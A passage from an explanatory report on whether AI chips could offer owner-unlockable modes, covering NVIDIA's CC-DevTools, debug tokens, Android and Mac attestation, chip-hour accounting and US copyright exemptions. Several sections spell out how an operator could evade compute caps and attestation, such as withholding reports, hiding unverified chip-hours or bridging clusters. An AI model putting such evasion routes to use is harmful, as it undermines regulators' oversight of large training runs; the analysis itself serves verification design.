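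For example, Android supplies the identity of the app that requested the key. On an unlocked phone, a modified system could name the hospital's app when another program made the request. The server should therefore check the boot state in the hardware-enforced list before trusting anything in the list that Android fills in. It should also request a new key when it needs current information, because the certificate describes the phone as it was when the hardware created the key.

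Phones can prove their serial numbers in a similar way. The secure hardware keeps its own copy of the identifiers set at the factory, so an owner who unlocks the phone can change the serial number that Android displays but not the one that the hardware attests. The phone can also destroy this copy permanently. Only a repair centre should be able to create a new copy, because users could otherwise obtain certificates for false serial numbers.

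### Chromebooks

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's ChromeOS, describes developer mode as the first step to tinkering with a Chromebook. The mode gives the owner a command line with full administrator rights and lets them install another operating system. It also turns off verified boot, the Chromebook's check on its operating system. Turning the mode on or off removes the user accounts and their data.

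On two early models, the owner used a paperclip to move a small switch inside the security-lock slot. The first restart afterwards erased the machine and made the owner wait, but later restarts skipped both steps. The Chromium project says the erasure and delay help prevent someone from quickly replacing the system while the owner is away.

Owners unlock other models from the keyboard. Acer tells them to hold Escape, Refresh and the power button during start-up, then press Control and D, and confirm. This proves that someone is at the machine, but not that they own it. Unlocking erases the accounts, so a thief can't get the owner's files but can still use the hardware. Chromium's design document *Developer Mode* treats theft as outside its scope.

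The document also distinguishes developers, who want to install their own system and are comfortable with a screwdriver, from ordinary users, who may not understand a warning screen at all. The designers didn't want to ask ordinary users for decisions they couldn't make sensibly. A physical switch or an unusual key combination helps because people are unlikely to use either by accident.

On a managed Chromebook, the administrator can block the mode, so the employer decides whether an employee who uses the machine every day can unlock it.

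Developer mode doesn't unlock everything on a Chromebook. MrChromebox's *Developer Mode*, a guide for people who install other systems on Chromebooks, explains that certain start-up flags are in a section of firmware that is normally read-only. To change them, the owner also has to disable the firmware's write protection. Chromium's *Debugging Features* explains that users can turn on debugging features only from the first set-up screen, before anyone has signed in. A Chromebook already in use has to be wiped first, so nobody can add these features while another person's files are still there.

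At start-up, a Chromebook in developer mode shows the person using it a message that operating system verification is off. To check its staff's Chromebooks remotely, the hospital would need a signed record of each machine's mode. Alternatively, it could block developer mode in advance on the machines it manages.

### Macs with Apple silicon

Macs with Apple's own processors apply security settings separately to each installed operating system. An owner can keep a fully protected copy of macOS and install an experimental system beside it. Apple provides three policies:

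| Policy | What the Mac will start | How the owner selects it |
|---|---|---|
| Full Security | A system that Apple signed for that individual Mac | It is the default |
| Reduced Security | Any system with Apple's general signature, including older versions | A settings program in the recovery system |
| Permissive Security | Also a kernel (the core of an operating system) that the owner has approved | Command-line tools in the recovery system |

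The individual signature in Full Security also provides rollback protection. Apple numbers its security generations, and its signing server can refuse to sign software from any generation but the latest. Without the server, a Mac whose last recorded generation was 1 would accept software from generation 2 even if the latest was 5. An owner who chooses Reduced Security gives up this protection and can run older versions of macOS.

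To select Permissive Security, someone has to start the Mac by holding down its power button and then enter the owner's credentials. Asahi Linux's *Apple Silicon Platform Security*, from a project that develops Linux for these Macs, explains that the security processor refuses the change if either step is missing. Malware can't hold down the button and a thief probably won't know the credentials, so completing both steps is stronger evidence that someone is authorized to make the change than pressing a Chromebook's key combination.

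The Mac stores each system's settings in a policy file, which its security processor signs. A signature alone would leave an opening for an old copy. An attacker could save a permissive policy, wait for the owner to restore Full Security and then put the old file back with its signature intact. Apple prevents this with a secret value N, which the Mac keeps in protected storage. The policy contains a hash of N, and the Mac accepts the policy at start-up only if

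Hash(N) = the hash in the policy

When the owner changes a policy, the security processor replaces N and re-signs every policy on the Mac with the hash of the new N. The attacker's copy still contains the hash of the old N, so the Mac rejects it.

Even under Permissive Security, the Mac verifies its firmware and bootloader and starts only the kernel that the owner enrolled. To change that kernel, the owner has to repeat the procedure with the power button and credentials. Malware in the experimental system therefore can't secretly replace the kernel that the Mac starts.

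Apple leaves the disk intact when an owner lowers a policy. Some decryption keys become unavailable when a custom kernel starts, so that an untrusted system can't read a trusted system's data. This is more convenient than Android's erasure, but it relies on the separation between the systems. Asahi Linux describes data on every partition as readable after start-up unless the owner has turned on FileVault, which ties the disk's encryption to a password. That is hard to reconcile with Apple's description, and an owner with private files on the Mac would be wise to use FileVault.

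Organisations that manage Macs can check some of these settings remotely. Since macOS 14, Apple's signed attestation can include the secure boot policy, whether the Mac allows third-party kernel extensions (which run with the kernel's full privileges), and whether System Integrity Protection, which guards core system files, is on. The attestation also includes a freshness code, which works like a nonce. Because each operating system has its own policy, a report from macOS presumably describes only the macOS installation, so the hospital might not learn that the same Mac also has a permissive Linux system.

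Asahi Linux uses Apple's tools to set only its own part of the disk to Permissive Security. Its developers suspect that Apple offered this route partly so that enthusiasts wouldn't have to break macOS's protections to run their own code.

### NVIDIA's developer mode

The closest equivalent on an AI chip is CC-DevTools, the third setting beside CC-On and CC-Off. It exists because neither of the others lets an engineer study the performance of confidential computing properly:

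| Mode | Protections | Route that the driver uses | Performance counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Off | Off | Ordinary | On |
| CC-On | On | Confidential | Off |
| CC-DevTools | Off | Confidential | On |

The hospital's AI assistant might run much more slowly with CC-On, as Asad and Grunseid found some ordinary software did. CC-On turns off the counters that would help an engineer find the cause. The counters work with CC-Off, but the driver no longer takes the path that causes the delay. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explain that in DevTools mode, the driver follows the same paths as with CC-On but the counters stay on. The engineer can use NVIDIA's profiling tools in this mode to locate the delay, preferably with invented patient records.

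The host's administrator selects DevTools from the server's operating system or through its management controller. As with CC-On, the change requires a reset, which wipes the GPU's memory and keys regardless of which modes it is switching between. To return to CC-On, the administrator changes the setting and resets the GPU again.

DevTools therefore has a reliable erasure step and a simple way to switch back, but its proof of authority is weaker because whoever controls the host can choose the mode. In a cloud, that is the operator's hypervisor rather than the hospital. This makes sense for a machine that the operator owns, but the hospital depends entirely on being able to detect the change. The mode also gives the owner less freedom than an unlocked phone does, because it turns protections off without letting the owner load firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed.

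According to NVIDIA's release notes, a GPU in DevTools mode fails attestation. It fails even if its report is accurate and validly signed, because the verifier checks whether the GPU can protect data. A customer who sees only the overall failure can't tell a planned debugging session from tampering, so the hospital should also read the mode in the report.

People can end up in this mode by mistake. In *Is "CC mode = on" available?*, a user on NVIDIA's forum noticed that an example in the company's deployment guide set the mode to DevTools, and asked whether CC-On was allowed. The reply confirmed that it was, and that CC-On was the mode for full encryption. Anyone who copied the example unchanged would have run their work on an unprotected GPU, though an attestation check would have caught the mistake.

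DevTools doesn't solve every performance problem. According to the same release notes, profiling tools such as NVIDIA's Nsight don't work in Hopper's protected eight-GPU mode.

### Debug tokens and lifecycle fuses

Chip makers need deeper access than DevTools gives. If a customer returns a faulty processor, an engineer may have to stop it between instructions and read its internal registers. The same access could expose the processor's secrets, so makers usually close the debug connections before sale and keep a controlled way to reopen them.

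One method is a debug token, a short signed permission from the vendor. A typical exchange works like this:

1. The chip produces a nonce and sends it out with its own identifier.
2. The person who wants access forwards both to the vendor.
3. If the vendor agrees, it signs a token for that chip and that nonce.
4. The chip checks the token with a public key fixed at manufacture, then blocks access to its secrets and opens the permitted connections.

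The token contains

Sign(vendor's private key; chip identifier, nonce, permitted access)

Each item limits what someone can do with a leaked token. Without the identifier, one token could unlock every chip of that model, and without the nonce, the holder could reuse it years later. The last item might let an engineer read performance data but not stop the processor. In many designs, access ends at the next reset.

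The exchange is almost the same as the one in Petrie's proposed off-switch, where an outside authority signs a licence for a nonce from the chip. In both, the outside authority makes the final decision. If an owner needs the vendor's signature, the vendor can refuse, charge for it or go out of business. A token scheme is owner-unlockable only if the chip also accepts a key that the owner holds, or if the vendor has committed to sign for any owner who asks.

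The other common method is a lifecycle state, which the chip stores in fuses. Suppose a chip uses three fuses, where 0 means intact and 1 means burned:

000 (testing) → 001 (in use) → 011 (fault analysis) → 111 (retired)

Each step burns one more fuse. The debug connections are open during testing, closed while the chip is in use, and open again for fault analysis. By then, the chip should have destroyed its secrets or blocked access to them. Nobody can reset a burned fuse, so a chip that has entered fault analysis can never return to normal use. This suits a faulty chip, but an owner who did it to run an experiment on a working H100 would lose an expensive chip.

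| Method | Who approves it | How long it lasts | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-DevTools | The host's administrator | Until someone changes the mode and resets the GPU | Yes |
| Debug token | Usually the vendor | Often until the next reset | Yes |
| Lifecycle fuses | Usually the vendor | Permanently | No |

A remote party needs the report to show the GPU's mode, its debug fuses and the state of its debug connections. An H100's measurements already cover all three, so a verifier with the right reference values could detect open debug access even if the GPU were in CC-On mode.

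### No published design for a chip with governance limits

Nobody appears to have published a design for an owner-unlockable mode on an AI chip that enforces governance limits, which is not very surprising because most of those limits are still proposals. A designer could borrow parts from existing systems. The Open Compute Project's ownership scheme lets an owner prove authority by signing a challenge, which is more practical than pressing a button on each of several thousand GPUs. The chip could then wipe itself at the next reset, as NVIDIA's GPUs do, and include its unlocked state in its reports, as Android phones do.

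The erasure step is harder to apply to AI chips. It protects a phone owner's data from whoever unlocks the device, and on a rented GPU it would also protect the hospital's records from the operator. But a compute cap restricts the owner, who can keep a copy of the AI model on another machine. After unlocking and wiping the chip, the owner could reload the model and continue training without the cap.

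Erasure would affect the owner only if the chip lost something the owner couldn't restore. In Petrie and Aarne's proposal for encrypted links, approved chips share keys only with one another. If unlocking erased those keys, the chip could still compute alone or with other unlocked chips, but it couldn't read traffic from the approved cluster. A cap on a single chip doesn't depend on such a key, so the owner would lose only the time it takes to reload the model.

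## Does an unlock mode undermine attestation?

An unlock mode undermines some of the claims that attestation can support, but not all. Suppose an operator has 10,000 GPUs and may unlock any of them. The operator tells a hospital that its job ran on a locked chip, and tells a regulator that no job ran on an unlocked chip last month. The hospital can check the claim about its job with one attestation report, provided that an unlocked GPU can't sign as a locked one. The regulator can't check the claim about all jobs just by collecting reports, because the operator can withhold reports from GPUs that ran jobs while unlocked.

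### When the report on a single job still holds

The hospital can rely on its report if the unlock mode meets four conditions:

- Fixed code, which the owner can't change, reads the lock state before any of the owner's code runs.
- The key that signs reports depends on that state.
- The chip erases its secrets whenever the state changes.
- The state can't change during a session.

A chip could meet all four by handling an unlock request like this:

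1. The chip resets, and fixed code wipes the memory, the session keys and any keys reserved for locked chips.
2. The fixed code records the new state in protected storage and reads it back.
3. It derives the attestation key from the chip's secret and the state, in the same way that DICE uses firmware measurements.
4. It blocks access to the chip's secret and the stored state until the next reset, then starts the owner's firmware.

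The two states then produce different keys:

K(locked) = KeyGen(KDF(chip secret, firmware measurement, "locked"))

K(unlocked) = KeyGen(KDF(chip secret, firmware measurement, "unlocked"))

Firmware on an unlocked chip could write "locked" in a report, but the certificate for its key would identify the chip as unlocked, so the hospital's verifier would reject the report.

Each condition prevents a different kind of cheating:

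| Missing condition | What the operator could do | What the hospital would see |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code reads the state first | Run code that tells the chip it is locked | A valid "locked" report from an unlocked chip |
| The key depends on the state | Write "locked" in a report and sign it with the usual key | The same |
| The chip erases its secrets | Unlock the chip after the job and read what remains in memory | An accurate report, though the records have leaked |
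| The state can't change during a session | Pass the check, then unlock the chip while the job runs | A report that was accurate only when the chip signed it |

Android phones get a similar result without changing the signing key. According to A-SIT Plus, a start-up program that nobody can alter checks the bootloader. The bootloader then determines the boot state, which the phone's secure hardware signs. This works only if the owner's code can't reach the secure hardware, so an unlock mode on an AI chip shouldn't open debug connections to the processor that signs reports.

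NVIDIA's DevTools mode meets most of these conditions, because changing the mode wipes the GPU and the attestation report lists the mode. NVIDIA hasn't made clear whether the signing key depends on the mode, but this matters less on an H100 because the H100 runs only NVIDIA's firmware in every mode.

The operator might also have an unlocked GPU forward the hospital's challenge to a locked one. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* warns of a similar trick, in which a real phone answers for a virtual one. As with any substituted GPU, the remedy is to tie the report to the encrypted session. Someone who has physically extracted a locked chip's key can forge reports whether or not the chip has an unlock mode.

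### What the all-jobs claim needs

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that developers could report their training selectively if regulators don't know which devices were in a cluster. To support the all-jobs claim, the operator needs an inventory of its chips, a counter of mode changes on each chip, and an account of all the hours the chips could have run.

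The chip inventory lets a regulator notice when an operator withholds reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes software that issues certificates for the computing work a cluster has done. If the verifier knows how many chips exist and the operator says they ran almost continuously, the operator can account for all that capacity only by disclosing every certificate. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. The regulator would also have to count any chip that isn't reporting as unlocked until someone inspected it. Otherwise, the operator could hide a working chip by calling it broken.

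Even daily reports from every chip could miss something. The operator could unlock a GPU at noon, run a job and lock it again at midnight, and the GPU would accurately report "locked" on both mornings. A counter that fixed code increases at every change of mode would reveal this:

| Report | State | Mode changes so far |
|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | Locked | 14 |
| Tuesday morning | Locked | 16 |

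If the count had stayed at 14, the GPU would have been locked throughout, even if it sent no other reports. The counter doesn't show how long the GPU was unlocked. Measuring that would require a protected meter of the chip's running time in each mode. O'Gara and colleagues propose signed measurements of clock cycles, which could serve as such a meter. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) points out that measurements inside a chip depend on tamper-resistant ways of reading them and on attested monitoring firmware, neither of which exists yet.

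### An illustrative account of chip-hours

Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which an operator shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. The following figures are invented for illustration. A data centre has 10,000 GPUs, a month has 720 hours, and the reports cover 7.0 million chip-hours in locked mode:

10,000 × 720 = 7.2 million chip-hours available

7.2 million − 7.0 million = 200,000 chip-hours missing

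Suppose each GPU can do 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a little above the A100's 16-bit peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴. The missing time could then hold

200,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.9 × 10²³ operations,

or about 3% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. An operator would have to combine gaps of this size from 35 months, or from 35 similar data centres, to hide a run that large. The regulator should therefore add up the gaps over time and across sites instead of clearing each month separately.

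The same gap could mean that 278 GPUs never reported, or that all 10,000 were silent for 20 hours. A 20-hour silence across the whole site might be due to a power cut or maintenance, and electricity supply records could confirm it. An innocent explanation would be harder to find for 278 chips that never reported.

*Chinchilla*, an earlier AI model, gave its name to a paper on this kind of monitoring, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The paper calculates the smallest number of chips that could complete a prohibited run:

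minimum chips = H / (a × T)

Here H is the number of operations in the run, a is the number each chip performs per second, and T is the time available in seconds. At the rate in the example, a 10²⁵ run needs about 9,600 GPUs to finish in a month but only about 800 to finish in a year, so a small gap in the inventory matters much more if it persists.

The estimate of 3% could also be too low. An A100 can do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so if the GPUs in the example could do the same, the gap might hold about 6% of the threshold. The 7.0 million attested hours show only that the chips were locked. If the lock doesn't limit training, the regulator also needs to know what the locked chips were doing. An operator can also hide work inside a declared job. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared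 at 10²⁵ operations might involve 1.5 × 10²⁵. The operator could overstate how much it repeated and use the difference for something else.

A power meter outside the chips would keep working after the owner unlocked them, but it is a poor substitute for this account. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much undeclared work an A100 could do without its electricity use revealing it. In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 116% of the GPU's capacity in the declared number format, exceeding 100% because it may use a faster format. That worst case may not be achievable on a real chip, but a schedule they devised to match the expected energy use hid at least 41%. The worst-case figure fell to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work under known conditions. By comparison, the missing hours in the example are 2.8% of the total, assuming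 the chips' reports are trustworthy.

### When services refuse every unlocked device

Attestation can also undermine unlocking. An owner may be free to unlock a phone, but that freedom is worth much less if their bank, employer and payment app then block the phone.

Many Android apps check phones through Google's Play Integrity service, which gives developers labels based partly on hardware attestation. On phones with Android 13 or later, Google sets these requirements:

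| Label | Bootloader | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Basic integrity | Locked or unlocked | The phone can produce a hardware attestation |
| Device integrity | Locked | A certified operating system from the phone's manufacturer |
| Strong integrity | Locked | The same, plus security updates within the last year |

Google says the service blocks nobody and developers decide how to use the labels. For example, an app could ask for extra identification on a less trusted phone, or a game could group such phones on one server. Google's *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* advises developers to collect results before enforcing anything, then introduce enforcement gradually. It also states that apps using Play Integrity features have 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. Google gives no method for this figure, which is its own, and developers who adopt the service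 may also be more careful about security in other ways.

Some apps don't work on modified phones. Punto Informatico's *GrapheneOS* reports that Google Wallet doesn't work on a phone with an unlocked bootloader or a custom operating system, so its owner can't use it for contactless payments.

GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android for Google's Pixel phones, is the most prominent critic. Users can relock the bootloader after installing it, which puts the phone in the "SelfSigned" state. But Google hasn't certified GrapheneOS, so it can't get the device label. In its *attestation compatibility guide*, GrapheneOS asks app developers to use Android's hardware attestation directly. An app could then accept these phones if their key is on GrapheneOS's published list, which covers about 20 Pixel models.

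The technical part of this argument is strong, because the phone already provides the information a bank needs to tell GrapheneOS from an unknown system. GrapheneOS also complains that Google's checks accept phones that have had no security updates for a decade. Google's definitions partly support this, since only the strong label requires recent updates. When Google added that requirement in May 2025, it estimated that strong results would fall by about 14.5%.

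Google's Play Integrity service does save developers work, though. Developers who check attestation directly have to add new keys as GrapheneOS supports more phones, and keep track of revoked keys. Google also warned them that they had to prepare for a change of root certificate in February 2026, which developers using Play Integrity didn't have to do. The bank would also have to decide which alternative systems are well maintained. The GrapheneOS project says its system is more secure than those Google certifies, but a bank can't be expected to rely on every project's claims about its own security.

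GrapheneOS also disputes Google's motives, saying that these refusals serve the company's business interests, not security. Cybernews' *Google is waging war against us, GrapheneOS says, mentions prison time* reports that GrapheneOS has more recently accused Google of using licensing terms to pressure phone makers that might work with the project, and that it expects Google to stop letting owners unlock Pixels. These are one party's allegations. Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems*, which covers related complaints about Google and Apple, reports that neither company had responded publicly.

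Three European companies that sell phones without Google's services (Volla, Murena and Iodé) are developing an open-source alternative called Unified Attestation. Hardwareluxx's *Android ohne Google* reports that GrapheneOS opposes Unified Attestation too, because another central service could reproduce the same problem. GrapheneOS would prefer banks and governments to publish security requirements and let independent bodies certify any system that meets them.

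AI chips could end up in the same position. A GPU in DevTools mode fails NVIDIA's attestation outright, which is appropriate if it would process patient records. But a customer testing software on invented data has no privacy reason to refuse the GPU. If cloud companies and regulators looked only at the overall attestation result, an unlocked chip could become useless even for work that doesn't need the protections.

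### Attesting a computer that its owner controls

Online games have a similar conflict on ordinary PCs. Publishers try to stop cheating with software that runs in the kernel, and much of it doesn't support Linux. Gedela and Yaswanth (2026), in *TPM-Attest*, propose that a Linux computer attest to its state before it joins a game:

1. The game server sends a nonce that is valid for 30 seconds.
2. Linux keeps a log of the program and library files that have run since start-up, and the computer's TPM holds a running hash of that log.
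3. The TPM signs the nonce together with its records of the start-up process and the log.
4. The server compares these with approved values and either lets the player in or refuses.

The first check took 15 seconds and later ones about 3. Gedela and Yaswanth ran 100 sessions of each of five kinds of tampering, including altered programs, replayed reports and simulated TPMs. The server rejected all 500, but repeating a scripted attack 100 times shows little more than trying it once. In separate tests, two attacks succeeded by changing the game's memory while it was running, because the log covers only files. The researchers had expected this and left such attacks outside the system's scope.

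The system is much stricter with owners who customise their computers. According to the paper, enrolling a Machine Owner Key changes the TPM's record of the secure boot settings, and the server then refuses the player. This claim is based on the system's design, as none of the reported tests enrolled such a key.

Gedela and Yaswanth call the conflict the "Linux Customisation Paradox". Linux users expect to build their own kernels, but the kernel keeps the log, so a player who controls the kernel could falsify the entries. The design therefore doesn't meet the condition that the code taking the measurements must be fixed. The TPM's start-up record could still show that an unfamiliar kernel had started, but the server couldn't trust anything that kernel logged afterwards.

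An AI chip could avoid this part of the problem by keeping its measuring code separate from the firmware the owner can replace. The chip could then report the hash of the owner's firmware accurately, though the hospital would still have to decide whether to trust that firmware.

### Can an enforced limit coexist with a free unlock?

If a chip only reports whether a limit is in place, unlocking the chip changes the report, and a regulator can respond. An enforced limit is supposed to work without that response. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes rules built into a chip, which prevent violations directly, from verification, which relies on someone to identify and punish violators. It therefore seems that a chip can't enforce a limit that its owner is free to unlock.

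An unlock mode undermines attestation if the owner may remove the limit at any time, for any purpose and at no cost, because the limit is then voluntary. But an unlock mode can give the owner considerable freedom without going that far.

One option is to restrict when the owner can unlock the chip. Petrie and colleagues propose binding commitments, in which an owner accepts a set of rules for a fixed period and can't cancel them early. The chip can prove to others that the commitment exists. Suppose two companies make commitments that end on 31 December and promise to renew them by 1 October. If one doesn't renew, the other has three months' warning before any chip can be unlocked.

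Another option is to leave some rules in place after unlocking. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip whose operating licence has expired could fall back to a basic set of rules that always allows small-scale work. An unlocked chip could likewise run any firmware the owner liked but exchange data quickly only within a small group of chips. At the rate in the chip-hour example, eight GPUs running for a year would perform about 10²³ operations, or 1% of the EU's threshold. The limit would work only if the owner could not alter the part of the chip that restricts its connections. Mistakes in these rules could also be hard to correct, because nobody could reliably force owners to install an update.

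The limit can also be outside the chip. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, say, 128 chips that communicate quickly with one another but too slowly with the outside world to take part efficiently in a larger training run. Network equipment would impose this restriction, and inspectors and cameras would monitor the equipment for changes. Unlocking all 128 chips would not affect the restriction. At the same rate as before, the chips would need more than six years to complete a 10²⁵-operation run on their own.

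So the view is too strong, although these compromises protect only some limits. They suit rules about large training runs, which need many connected chips. But the owner of one unlocked chip could still break a rule about what a single chip may do, such as a requirement to run a particular model only with its filter on.

Limits on connections also depend on keeping locked and unlocked chips apart. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could bridge clusters by passing along the averaged updates that chips exchange during training. If unlocking removed a chip's connection limits, the owner could build that bridge without an attack. Locked chips would therefore have to refuse fast connections to unlocked ones, and an owner who wanted to run experimental firmware across thousands of GPUs at full speed would still need someone's permission.

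## Do researchers need unlocked chips?

Most AI researchers never need to change a chip's firmware. Someone who trains a model writes software that sends kernels to the GPU, which runs them regardless of who wrote them. Interpretability researchers, who look inside a model to work out how it produces its answers, can also use ordinary software, because the model's weights and intermediate results are in GPU memory, where their own programs can read and change them. Red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, need a copy of the model or an account with the company that runs it.

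| Research | What it needs | Available on an H100 today? |
|---|---|---|
| Training and interpretability | Ordinary software and the model's weights | Yes |
| Red-teaming a model | The model, or an account with its developer | Yes, if the developer allows it |
| Speeding up confidential computing | Performance counters | Mostly, in DevTools mode |
| Security of the driver's kernel module | Source code that the researcher can change and reload | Yes |
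| Security of the GPU's firmware | Readable firmware, and a way to run altered versions | Only with NVIDIA's help |
| New firmware, such as a compute meter | A way to run the researcher's own firmware | Only with NVIDIA's help |

Performance engineers need the counters that CC-On disables, and DevTools mode restores most of them without letting anyone replace firmware. Because this access is separate, fewer people have a reason to ask for a full unlock. Petrie and Aarne similarly write that their proposed guarantee processor should not significantly hinder development or debugging.

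Governance limits could get in the way of some research. A compute cap might stop an academic's training run, and a rule that a model may run only with its filter on would prevent a red-teamer from testing the model without it. The academic would need a higher cap and the red-teamer would need an exception to the rule, but neither would need to control the firmware.

### What outsiders could learn about the H100

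Security researchers have a stronger case for unlocked chips. When Gu and colleagues studied NVIDIA's confidential computing, they could modify only the kernel module to record what it did, because the rest of the system wasn't open source. That was enough to find weaknesses, including unencrypted bookkeeping data and registers that the host could still read. For parts they couldn't test, they offered "well-reasoned speculations" based largely on patents and a conference talk.

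For example, the patents and the talk differ on which processor puts the GPU into confidential mode, as they do on which one signs reports, and the team had no way to test which was right. Someone looking for a flaw in the code that changes the mode has to know where that code runs.

Proprietary hardware limited researchers even before NVIDIA sold GPUs with confidential computing. Graviton, a research design, proposed changes to the part of the GPU that receives commands. Because NVIDIA's GPUs are proprietary, Graviton's designers could evaluate it only by emulating the changed hardware in software. Other designs avoided hardware changes. SAGE used a protected area on an Intel processor to check the GPU, and Honeycomb analysed GPU programs before they ran. Gu and colleagues note that researchers generally have more freedom to customise other kinds of AI accelerator.

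An owner-unlockable mode would have let the team answer only some of its questions. By running their own firmware on the GSP, they could have recorded its messages to the other processors. But attestation reports remain trustworthy after an unlock only if the owner still can't access the signing key or the fixed code that reads the lock state. Those are among the parts an auditor most needs to examine, so the auditor would still need NVIDIA's source code or a special chip whose keys aren't trusted for attestation.

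### Nouveau and signed firmware

Firmware signing can hurt people who only want their hardware to work, as it did with Nouveau, a free, open-source Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs. Many NVIDIA cards start at a low clock speed, which the driver then has to raise ("reclocking"). Signed firmware began with the second version of NVIDIA's Maxwell generation in 2014, according to *nouveau*, the slides for a talk by Red Hat engineer Dave Airlie. After that, Nouveau's developers couldn't write their own firmware for the unit that controls clock speeds. NVIDIA supplied some firmware made for Nouveau, but none that could reclock a card.

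The cards still displayed a picture, but they ran slowly. Phoronix's *Open-Source NVIDIA Outlook Brighter Due To GSP Firmware, But Major Challenges Remain* describes Nouveau's performance as a mess from the GeForce GTX 900 series onwards, and attributes this to signed firmware and the lack of reclocking. NVIDIA later published documents on several generations of cards, including details of memory clocks and power states. TechRadar's *Nvidia gives a major boost to Nouveau open source driver for Linux* reported that this didn't solve the problem for the GTX 900 cards, which were stuck at their start-up speeds. Developers could learn from the documents how to control the hardware, but a card would still reject any firmware that NVIDIA hadn't signed.

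The improvement came from GSP firmware that NVIDIA introduced with its R515 driver, at first only for data-centre GPUs. This firmware can manage the clocks itself, and Nouveau now sends it requests through message queues, as described in *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver* in the Linux kernel documentation. Linux gained this support in version 6.7, in November 2023, about nine years after signing began.

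According to Nouveau's status page, support for clock speeds now depends on a card's generation:

| GPUs | Who can supply the firmware that sets the speed | What Nouveau can do |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler, the first Maxwell chips and some older cards | Nouveau's developers | Let the user choose a speed manually |
| Later Maxwell, Pascal and Volta | Only NVIDIA, which hasn't | Nothing, with "little hope" of a change |
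| Turing and newer | Only NVIDIA, which has | Adjust the speed automatically |

The middle row includes the GV100, the chip in NVIDIA's V100 accelerator, which many laboratories bought for AI. An owner who kept V100s running on an open driver after NVIDIA stopped supporting them would have slow machines. A Kepler card from 2012 can still run faster because its owner doesn't need NVIDIA's signature.

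The vendor's cooperation gave Nouveau users with newer cards the speed they wanted without an unlock, but owners of the cards in the middle row got nothing. The newer cards also depend on a large piece of closed firmware, which suits someone who wants working graphics but not someone who wants to audit or change the GPU's behaviour.

For data-centre chips, cost can be a bigger obstacle than signing. Collabora's *mesa 25.2 brings new hardware support for nouveau users* says most developers of NVK, the open Vulkan graphics driver for NVIDIA cards, have no access to a Hopper GPU, so they couldn't test their support for it. NVIDIA sells no consumer version of Hopper. A right to unlock a Hopper GPU such as the H100 wouldn't help these developers unless they also had access to one.

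### What US law allows

A researcher who can't get NVIDIA's permission might try to break the lock. In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) generally prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Firmware, like other software, is usually copyrighted, so defeating a signature check could break this law even if the researcher owns the chip.

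Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. The current set took effect on 28 October 2024, and includes one for "good-faith security research". According to the text in the Federal Register (2024), the exemption applies under these conditions:

- The researcher works on a lawfully acquired device, or has authorisation from the owner or operator of the computer.
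- The sole purpose is to test, investigate or correct a security flaw.
- The researcher works in an environment designed to avoid harm to the public.
- The researcher uses the results mainly to make that class of device, or its users, safer.
- Nobody uses or keeps the results in a way that makes copyright infringement easier.

A university that bought an H100 and looked for flaws in its firmware would probably qualify for the exemption. A researcher who rented the same GPU from a cloud company would need that company's authorisation. The exemption also doesn't protect researchers from other laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

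Other uses of an unlocked accelerator have less protection. One exemption allows repair, but only of devices designed primarily for consumers, so it doesn't cover an H100. The "jailbreaking" exemptions let owners run software of their choice on phones, smart televisions, voice assistants and routers, but not on servers or AI accelerators. A data-centre owner who replaced GPU firmware to keep old machines useful would therefore have trouble finding an exemption that applies.

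The Copyright Office also considered an exemption for research on AI models. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023) reports that Jonathan Weiss requested it so that researchers could bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to study bias, and could share their methods. The proposal grew to cover other "trustworthiness" research, such as studies of sexually explicit or copyright-infringing outputs.

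Opponents said the wording was so broad that it could affect products as unrelated as Blu-ray players, and that its supporters hadn't explained which protections they needed to circumvent. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency that advises on these exemptions, supported a version modelled on the security research exemption. It thought section 1201 didn't apply to most of the proposed work, but that certain prompts might count as circumvention. It also believed academics who said the law discouraged their research.

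The Register recommended refusing the proposed exemption, and the Librarian agreed. In the Register's view, the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own online platforms, so an exemption would not have helped. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office, who said that the request "simply is not within the scope of 1201" and that the decision wasn't a judgement on the research. The Librarian urged Congress to consider the wider issue. The decision leaves the exemption for security research on a chip in place. The Register's reasoning supports the view that people who study models mostly need access from the developers, which an unlocked GPU can't provide.

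The U.S. Copyright Office is already considering the next set of exemptions. Its *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists security research among the exemptions that people asked to renew by August 2026. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Register of Copyrights intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, which opponents contested. Renewed exemptions would last from October 2027 to October 2030. The Office has grouped the contested renewal and the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes, and the first comments are due on 7 December 2026.

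An exemption protects the researcher only from liability under section 1201. NVIDIA doesn't have to sign the researcher's firmware or publish its own, so someone with the legal right to test an H100 may still have no practical way to run altered code on it.

### Should every owner be able to unlock?

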